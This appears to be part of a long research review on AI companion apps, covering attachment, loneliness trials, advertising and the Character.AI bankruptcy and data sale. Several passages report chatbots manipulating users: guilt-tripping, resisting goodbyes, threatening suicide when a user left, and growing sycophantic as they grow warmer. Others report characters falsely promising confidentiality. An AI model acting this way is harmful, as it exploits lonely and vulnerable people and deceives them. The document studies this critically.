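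Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) offer some support. The study included 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said her character on Maoxiang, a companion app, repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she came to believe that he might need company more than she did. Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her.

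In the worst case, a woman had a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. It insulted her and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to leave, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway, but said the experience had made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

A user of the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and that trying to win him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. A message limit lets the company make money from such arguments, whether or not anyone planned it.

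Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online forums and contacted some people because they had posted about their relationships, so dramatic cases are probably over-represented. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so people do leave. Not all the replies were possessive. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, the character agreed that she should, though it added that she would always have it in the meantime.

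### Design or imitation

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", which is more than interviews can establish. A company could instruct a character to resist a goodbye, or train its model to produce whatever keeps people talking. But a language model also learns from human writing, in which lovers beg each other to stay, and it may reproduce this without anyone at the company asking for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their results, and whether the designers know about the behaviour.

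At least some of the replies could plausibly be imitation. The researchers tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the sample could include possessive characters because users like them. Also, six of the 16 people interviewed had their relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. A ChatGPT user who complained that he was tired of studying got a reply about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a girlfriend, so that message probably did not come from a plan to retain companion users.

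A company is plainly responsible for its app's levels, currencies and slot machines, because somebody had to design, price and build them. A model could not have picked them up from romantic novels. That does not prove that anyone meant to harm lonely people. Responsibility for a clingy reply to a goodbye is harder to assign at first, but a company that has read the published results and left the behaviour in place can hardly claim ignorance.

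Neither audit can show how these designs affect a person over months, because Rauh and colleagues recorded the experience of a new user and the farewell experiments measured a single goodbye. Staying an extra minute once is trivial, but only longer trials can measure whether it becomes a habit when it happens every night.

### Advertising inside the conversation

Some companion apps already show advertisements around their chats. In HiWaifu, Rauh and colleagues saw an unskippable full-screen video ad every time they opened a conversation. The ad is irritating but easy to recognise as advertising. Its placement rewards the company for each return visit rather than for a long conversation, which may be why the app suggests similar characters when a user closes a chat.

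An advertisement in the character's own messages would be harder to recognise. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) imagines a chatbot that recommends a mindfulness app when a user mentions feeling stressed, and another that imitates a bereaved user's dead relative and suggests products that bring back memories of that person. In April 2026, he reported that companion apps had not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, although OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

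Companion apps already advertise themselves this way. Figueroa cites the researcher Claire Boine, who had set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes of her downloading the app, the character messaged her that it missed her and offered a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. Her experience resembles the allegation in the complaint about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission.

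Figueroa argues that people are wary of a message they think comes from a seller, but trust one from a friend who seems to care about them. A paid recommendation in a companion's voice takes advantage of that trust, even if the product is good and everything the companion says about it is true. He therefore wants a ban on undisclosed promotion in these conversations and a clear separation between companionship and commerce.

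Even if a subscriber knows she is paying a business for the character's company, she may not know that a skincare firm has paid for its advice. Labeling the advice as an advertisement would fix this deception, but the company could still choose the advertisement based on what she had confided about her looks. A company that earns money this way has a reason to keep her confiding.

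## Trials of whether attachment outlasts the benefit

The critics' argument depends on users gradually coming to need the chatbot more while getting less from it. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it "wanting." The two usually go together, but wanting can outlast liking, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that stopped being fun months ago. People with severe drug or gambling addictions keep using or betting even though it harms them.

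If companion apps separate wanting from liking, a subscriber could keep paying after the relief has faded, without the company having to trick her into staying. Testing this requires weeks of contact with the app and a comparison group that gets something else.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test so far. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran two trials between April and June 2025. In the longer one, 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% were still taking part at the end. In the other trial, 1,506 people from the same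 pool had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey five weeks later.

The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how much it behaved as if it wanted a bond with the user. A relationship-seeking model is warm, jokes, shares things about itself and claims to have feelings and experiences. The researchers changed the model's internal workings rather than giving it written instructions, because a participant could undo such instructions by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool.

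A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one. They then used an automatic search to find a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, with two properties. Adding it to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made reserved replies more likely. The change can be written as

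new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets the whole vector, at 0.5 it gets half, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it becomes markedly cold and formal. The trials used these four settings and −0.5. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that higher settings seemed steadily warmer and that the replies still made sense.

The model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose along with its warmth. In automated tests, it went from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Those settings are stronger than any used in the trials, but the warmer chatbots in the trials were probably more sycophantic too. The results therefore concern a combination of behaviours, much like the one a companion app sells.

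The researchers also randomized whether each participant discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

### What four weeks did to liking and attachment

Participants answered most questions on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the warm settings (λ above 0) with the cool ones (λ below 0).

| Measure | Warm minus cool, in points | Over the four weeks |
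|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

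The warm models' advantage in engagingness shrank, which is the evidence that liking fades. But only about half of that decline came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings fell a little, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from the cool models, whose ratings rose by slightly more than that as people got used to them. In the last session, participants still found the warm models more engaging.

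The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly participants agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations were finished. The six-point difference between warm and cool models is solid because participants were randomly assigned to them. The increase over time is weaker evidence of growing attachment, because most of it came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. People who would not have minded a weekend without the chatbot might well have been sad to lose it altogether, even if they had become no more attached since the week before.

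Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in a good marriage, but nobody worries because the couple usually grows closer. In their trial, though, the sense of being understood declined as the sadness grew. Together, these changes fit the critics' account better than either does alone.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, as did engagement, and fell at full strength, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. A company that tried several levels of warmth and kept the one its users enjoyed most would therefore also choose the one that attached them most, even if it never measured attachment. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, about midway between the unaltered Llama model and the setting that attached people most.

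The warm chatbots had their full 11-point advantage in the first session. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and those ratings overstate how much people will enjoy the same warmth a month later.

Surprisingly, the chatbot's memory did not make it more engaging or likeable, though participants noticed when it remembered them. Judging by this trial, customers who pay Replika for "full memory" may get little for their money in the first month. The four-week trial was too short to show the effect of years of shared history.

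At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, although they had not been randomly assigned to the two trials. Some were probably just being polite. On average, participants said goodbye to warm chatbots no more often than to cool ones, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 16% came away feeling worse about it.

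### No discernible benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.

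Warm and cool chatbots had the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a margin of error of 0.05 either way. For social health, which includes most of the loneliness questions, the difference was 0.04 in favour of the warm chatbots, too small to distinguish from chance. Warmth lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but the effect faded over the weeks.

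These results rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth. They do not show how either chatbot compares with no chatbot. The closest comparison is with people who had a single session. Participants who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as those people, while participants who discussed policy had better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. The published margin of error for the 0.09 figure is oddly lopsided (0.08 to 0.25), so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

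The health result is also limited evidence about a remedy for loneliness, because the sample was a cross-section of British adults, many of whom were not lonely. Averaging across everyone could hide a benefit to those who were.

### From distress to demand

The loop works only if attachment brings people back. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was and what participants discussed with it. After a month of conversations, participants who had talked to a warm chatbot expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, as did those who had discussed emotional matters. A single session had no such effect. Because the assignment was random, the conversations probably increased demand for AI companionship, at least as participants reported it.

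Participants who felt more separation distress also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship later. A seller would profit from this link, but it is only an association. Someone who already liked the idea of an AI friend would be sadder to lose one and keener to find another, even if the sadness did not cause the keenness.

The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because their sadness rose over the month while their liking fell. Warm chatbots added about one such person for every 23 exposed. Warm chatbots discussing emotional matters added one for every 11 when compared with cool ones discussing policy, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

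"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification depends on the direction of each change, not its size, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. The researchers also set the length and number of the conversations and paid people to have them, so nobody had the chance to find the chatbot hard to give up or to regularly neglect a friend for it. The trial is good evidence that design can produce attachment, but only suggestive evidence about dependence.

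### Experiments that found relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are more encouraging for sellers of companions. It tests a claim the researchers heard in an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, that lonely people use these apps and feel less lonely as a result. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session. Some chatted with an AI companion, a person, or an AI they had been led to believe was a person. Others watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as the person did, and better than the videos.

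In another experiment, people used a companion over seven days and a control group did not. Loneliness fell consistently after use. A further experiment compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple bot that could do only basic tasks. Relief depended more on whether people felt heard than on how well the chatbot conversed. People also expected less relief from a companion than they got, so some who could benefit may never try one.

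These effects are real, but De Freitas has since described them more narrowly. The 2024 abstract of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* states that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published version instead reports "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In his 2026 review, De Freitas adds that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next and calls the relief "acute rather than durable".

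The loop would require relief that wears off by the next evening, but a week is too short to tell whether the relief comes at the expense of the rest of the user's life.

Some longer studies also report benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week trial he co-authored, in which a wellness-oriented companion reduced college students' loneliness and made them feel more connected to their university than students without the app. Its purpose was closer to a therapy app's than to Replika's. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* mentions South Korean students whose loneliness fell by 15% over four weeks of using a social chatbot. That fall should be compared with the change among students without a chatbot, because people often join such studies when they feel low and feel better a month later anyway.

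The clearest null result comes from a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which De Freitas also summarises. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games, and found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the view that AI companions are addictive by nature, although the participants had not chosen to use one.

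### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

In the randomised comparisons, voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Neither result suggests that intimacy with a chatbot directly leads to dependence.

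People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had, and the advantage of voice was smaller among them. But participants chose how long to chat. A lonely person with an empty evening has more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot, so this pattern could appear even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Critics who cite the trial as proof that heavy use causes loneliness are relying on its weakest evidence.

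The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as De Freitas notes, so it can show which kind of chatbot leaves people lonelier but not whether they would have been better off with none.

### A month of personal conversations in France

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, supplied the missing comparison by asking half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any generative AI tool they liked, for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people, which makes this one of the largest experiments on the question.

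The people assigned to chat became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the others. They ate more dinners alone and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. This combination is very close to what the critics predict.

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, their plan for the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) reasoned that daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and return to others in better spirits. They also thought the conversations might encourage rumination, or replace human company because they were easier, and that a chatbot that sided with the user in every quarrel might harden grievances. After the results were in, Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine such conversations leaving someone less inclined to call a friend or go out.

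But the control group did nothing new, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day. Writing about their problems in a notebook for a month might also have lowered people's spirits. Other trials give some support to this possibility. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health when people discussed feelings than when they discussed policy with the same chatbot, and in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who discussed personal topics also fared slightly worse on loneliness.

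With so many participants, even a tiny effect can be statistically reliable. According to the plan, 8,000 people would finish, which would let the trial detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. An effect near that size would matter across a population but would be hard for any one person to notice. It would also nearly fit within the margin of error of Kirk and colleagues' comparison with their single-session group, so the two trials may not conflict.

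Participants recorded their own compliance, and the researchers did not see the conversations. They were also following instructions, most likely with general-purpose assistants. Someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce may get more out of it than someone who has to tell ChatGPT something personal for a study.

### A classmate, or no assistant at all

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students texted daily with a chatbot called Sam, texted with another first-year student chosen at random, or wrote a short journal entry, over two weeks. The team designed Sam to be supportive in the ways relationship research recommends. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student became less lonely, although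 Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners.

This result may differ from the earlier finding that a companion works as well as a person because the person in that experiment was a stranger for a single session, while a fellow student is no longer a stranger after two weeks. That student may know people worth meeting, and she needs support herself. Students were more likely to return care when texting a person. Muldoon and Parke had argued that a chatbot gives its user nobody to look after, and Li suggests that this explains her result.

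De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered one day's conversation on the next. The meeting could have given the human pairs a head start. Still, a lonely university student can usually meet someone in person, so the comparison is fair for her. It is less relevant to a housebound person who cannot.

When the study ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot, Sam, and then the journal writers. Sam was a research tool with no subscription or daily rewards, so we can infer little from this result about an app whose maker has spent years improving retention.

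Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent longer socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

Most of these people had used AI for work and errands, and 84% named productivity as their most frequent use. They reported asking other people for help when they went without it. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet can lead to socializing, such as having lunch together, that asking ChatGPT can't. So an assistant can displace human contact even when the user isn't attached to it.

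In the recursive version of the critics' argument, AI products help cause the loneliness that other AI products relieve. The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports the first part of this, with experimental evidence that an ordinary assistant can make people a little lonelier. However, the participants knew they had given up AI, and people who have just been asked to live without it may make a special effort to see friends. The trial also does not show that anyone bought an AI companion because of that loneliness.

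### Whether loneliness leads to chatbots or chatbots to loneliness

Like Gallup's survey of young people, other surveys find that those who use AI for company are lonelier than the rest. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, describes this pattern among nearly 3,300 people in Germany, particularly men and the young. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* summarises research by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon on people who turn to chatbots for companionship. Wellbeing was lowest among those who chatted most often, disclosed most and lacked human relationships. Like Gallup's survey, these studies cannot show whether the loneliness and low wellbeing came before or after the AI use.

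Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

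Both may be true, since a person could turn to a chatbot because she has few friends, feel more isolated on some evenings because she uses it, and still have as many friends at the end of the year. That loop would be milder than the one critics fear. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If those who became loneliest were more likely to drop out, the results could be too reassuring.

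A panel study also cannot rule out a third factor that causes both loneliness and chatbot use. Someone who loses her job may become lonely and start using a chatbot in the same month, and the survey would record the two changes together.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different comparison groups, and the findings don't contradict one another. Chatbots help more than an evening of doing nothing but less than a classmate does. Warm chatbots are no better for health than cool ones, and people who spend a month having personal conversations with a chatbot end up worse off than those who go about their ordinary lives.

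The clearest relief comes within a single session, but the warning signs take weeks to appear. Many people keep an AI companion for longer than any randomised trial has lasted, sometimes for years.

Trial participants also differ from paying customers. Researchers mostly recruited from the general public or from universities and told participants when to chat. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a sample closer to the paying customers. It surveyed 303 people who already used companions, then followed 110 of them through four weekly conversations with a generic research chatbot. By the third week, these users' views of the generic chatbot had moved close to their views of their own companions. This is some evidence that a research chatbot can stand in for a commercial one, at least for people who already use companions. It also suggests that much of the relationship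 comes from the user.

An average can hide serious harm to a minority of users. Suppose that a chatbot makes one user in 20 worse off by one standard deviation, a serious decline, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, the edge of the margin of error that Kirk and colleagues report for emotional health. Their trial could easily have missed such a group. Those users would matter to a seller because they may be the ones who stay longest and buy the most extras.

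### The steps that remain untested

The trials give good support to the critics' claim that a developer can make people more attached to a chatbot without making them any healthier. They also give moderate support to displacement, the step that Muldoon and Parke offered the least support for. In France, people ate alone more often when they talked to AI every day, and in the deactivation trial, participants saw more people once they stopped using it.

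The last step in the critics' argument, that the need persists or grows and the user keeps paying, has the least support. The French trial found a small increase in loneliness among people, most of whom had not asked for a companion. None of these trials followed lonely subscribers to see whether they became lonelier or found the app harder to give up, or whether they renewed for either reason.

Researchers could run such a study by recruiting people who already pay for Replika or Nomi and randomly offering half of them money to stop for a month, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT. They could record how often participants eat dinner alone and how many hours they spend with friends. They could also ask how much money each person would accept to give up the app for another week, a question that Fréget and colleagues included in their plan. If the people who kept the app became lonelier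 and also demanded more money to give it up, that would be strong evidence for the critics' claim.

Asking attached people to give up a companion is ethically difficult, given how strongly Replika's users grieved in 2023. A gentler trial would offer half of the subscribers help with cutting down their use and let them keep the companion.

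## Character.AI: a bankrupt company and the sale of its users' chats

Companion firms rarely publish the accounts that would show whether attached users make them money. One set became public in October 2026, when Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn declaration on how much people used the app, what they paid and what they cost the company. The fullest account of the declaration is Rijo's (2026) *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

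Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied Replika and farewells) founded Character.AI in November 2021. According to Contrary Research, they had worked on conversational models at Google and left because it hesitated to release them. Character.AI's users chat with characters that they or other users have created, many based on figures from books, films and games. The company calls this entertainment, and some people do use it as interactive fiction, but others have treated a character as a friend, confidant or lover.

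Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology and hired both founders back. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* notes that several AI start-ups have made similar deals, which often left what remained of those start-ups struggling to survive.

### Young users and the lawsuits

Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, and about 2.1 million of them, or one in ten, belong to people who registered as minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The true share of minors is probably higher, because a child can enter an adult's date of birth.

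In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). At least seven families have sued over suicides or mental health problems they attribute to the app, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

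The company settled several of these suits in 2026. Garcia's case was settled and dismissed in October, so no court decided whether a chatbot contributed to her son's death. Her complaint alleges that his attachment deepened as his life got worse, which is the critics' argument in its most extreme form, but this remains an allegation.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued, alleging that the company failed to get parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that it did so. The company acknowledges that it trains its models on users' conversations, so the dispute is mainly about consent and disclosure. If Kentucky is right, the company used what children confided to improve a product that other children then confided in.

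In October 2025, the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and over several months it removed their access. The change was voluntary, and the states worry that a new owner could reverse it.

### What two hours a day cost

Adams told the court that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo notes that it is unclear whether the company measured this before or after it excluded minors from open-ended chat. Either way, few apps keep people for that long. Character.AI's bankruptcy therefore suggests that attachment alone is not enough to make a companion business profitable.

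Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the declaration that show why. Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026. Even at that rate, eight months of revenue would have totaled $42.4 million, too little to cover computing, let alone salaries.

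PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes a business whose costs rise with every conversation. A chatbot has to generate each reply afresh, whereas a streaming service spends almost nothing extra when a subscriber watches another episode. Attached users have a lot of conversations, which adds to the chatbot company's costs.

Most users paid nothing. Basic chat was free, and a flat $9.99 a month bought extras such as voice calls. The app had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024 and 20 million monthly users two months later, so roughly 0.7% of users were paying. Adams gave no newer subscriber count, but subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026. At $9.99 each, that implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. The number would be somewhat higher if many subscribers had discounts.

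Dividing these totals by the number of users and the hours they spent gives rough figures per user and per hour for the month with the highest revenue. The computing figure, however, is the average for January to August.

| | Per month | Per user per month | Per hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | 21 cents | 0.3 cents |
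| Total revenue | $5.3 million | 44 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Computing | $7.0 million | 58 cents | 1.0 cents |

The hourly figures assume that all 12 million people used the app for two hours every day. If the two-hour average covers only the days when a person opened the app, the total hours are lower and every hourly figure rises in proportion, but computing still costs more than users bring in. Some of the computing was also used to adapt models rather than to run chats.

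An hour of use cost the company about a cent, so subscribers were very profitable. Someone who paid $9.99 a month and chatted for two hours a day used about 60 cents' worth of computing. Even a subscriber who chatted around the clock would have used about $7 worth, so heavy use reduced the company's margin but never eliminated it, although voice calls probably cost more than text.

The losses came from the 98% of users who did not subscribe. They paid nothing, and until mid-2025 each hour they spent on the service cost the company money and earned it none, unless it eventually led them to subscribe. One subscription covered the computing costs of about 17 average users, but there were about 43 users for every subscriber.

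The bankruptcy is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than it appears. The company probably did make money from the attachment of the few people who subscribed. It failed partly because it gave the same product away to millions of others, hoping that enough of them would start paying.

### Why an app would hold people at a loss

In tests by De Freitas and colleagues, Character.AI's characters resisted more than a quarter of users' farewells. The app carried no advertising at the time, and each extra minute from a non-paying user cost the company money, so immediate revenue cannot explain the resistance. Imitation of human writing might.

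But the company also had longer-term reasons to want heavy use. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes the company's strategy as letting anyone start for free and then converting the heaviest users into subscribers. The company also needed investors to cover its losses until the app made money, and two hours of use a day is an impressive figure to show them. A start-up can therefore have a strong incentive to deepen users' attachment well before it earns money from them by doing so. The critics' argument depends on users' payments, so it would need a further step to cover this case.

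### Advertising and purchases come late

The company tried to close the gap both by spending less on each hour of chat and by earning more from it. It moved to cheaper processors, cut staff, and adapted freely available models instead of developing its own. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of generating a given amount of text. Monthly users had also fallen from 20 million to 12 million, which probably reduced the computing bill. Some of the users it lost were presumably teenagers, few of whom are likely to have been paying.

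Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026 to earn more. Advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, nearly as much as subscriptions. Advertising and subscriptions account for the whole $5.3 million, so in-app purchases either earned very little or the company counted them under subscriptions.

With advertising, an hour of a free user's time earned about a third of a cent, up from nothing. Computing for that hour cost a cent, so on average the company still lost money when a free user stayed longer, though less than before. If computing became about two-thirds cheaper while advertising rates held, the company would break even on that hour, and any further saving would make long conversations profitable.

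Computing has been getting cheaper quickly, so high costs may not keep protecting users. A firm that designs clingy characters could go bankrupt, while one that designs equally clingy characters later could prosper.

Competitors have managed these costs differently. According to Sacra, Replika is much smaller but earns more per user because it relies more on subscriptions, while Chai reached about $40 million in annual revenue with over 10 million users, partly by running smaller models. That is about 33 cents per user per month, less than Character.AI earned, but Chai needs less revenue per user if its models are cheap enough to run.

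Lawsuits made Character.AI's position worse. Adams cited potential liabilities and dealings with regulators among the causes of the bankruptcy, and Rijo reports that they deterred investors. But according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company's filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Koebler sees the bankruptcy as a sign that AI companies generally cannot cover their costs. The lesson for companion apps is narrower, because a firm with cheaper models or a larger share of paying users might have survived.

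A seller that expects to pay legal costs for serious harm has a financial reason to prevent it, which a calculation based only on monthly fees and cancellations leaves out. But a lawsuit requires an injury that a court can recognise, so someone who has merely spent two years of evenings with a chatbot and seen less of her friends is unlikely to sue.

### Disney, and a buyer three weeks old

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, puts its remaining cash at $59.4 million, enough for about seven months of losses. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if nobody offered to keep it running.

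Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. The bid did not include the app. Disney had already hired most of the staff. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission.

A less familiar buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, bid for the app. It was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose its offer of $10 million in cash as the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

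The auction raised the price considerably. The company announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings is the backup buyer if the platform sale falls through.

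The court had approved neither sale by early December. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around the end of the month.

The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate and about 3% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. It is still a lot to pay for an app that loses money every month. The new owner would have to reduce those losses, most obviously by using cheaper models, showing more advertising, and raising prices or charging users more often.

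In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company states that it wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, though Smirks and Pangs agreed to take on certain liabilities. If the judge approves the sale on these terms, the buyer gets the users and their chats without most of the claims over how the old company treated those users.

### What is in the chats

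In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the sale terms. They say the data includes sexually explicit exchanges that both children and adults had with characters. Other users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the chats come with profiles, IP addresses and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

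People wrote these things because they believed they were talking in private, and the characters encouraged them to think so. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, quoted one character's answer to a question about confidentiality: "I'm here as a safe, confidential space". The company's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell personal information for money, but allowed it to transfer that information if the company itself were sold. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

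A company could sincerely promise confidentiality and still end up selling the chats, because in bankruptcy it has a duty to raise money for its creditors. People confided in characters because they were attached to them, and those chats can become an asset even if the business never made a profit. Removing names doesn't offer much protection. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that months of detailed conversation can still identify a person.

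The company denies that the deal is a sale of data. It argues that Smirks and Pangs is buying a platform to run, and that the chats have to move with it so that users can keep their characters and histories. This is a serious argument, because Replika's users grieved when their characters merely changed, and many people on Character.AI would be distressed to lose theirs completely. If the court barred the transfer of any chats, it would protect users' secrets but end relationships that some of them value.

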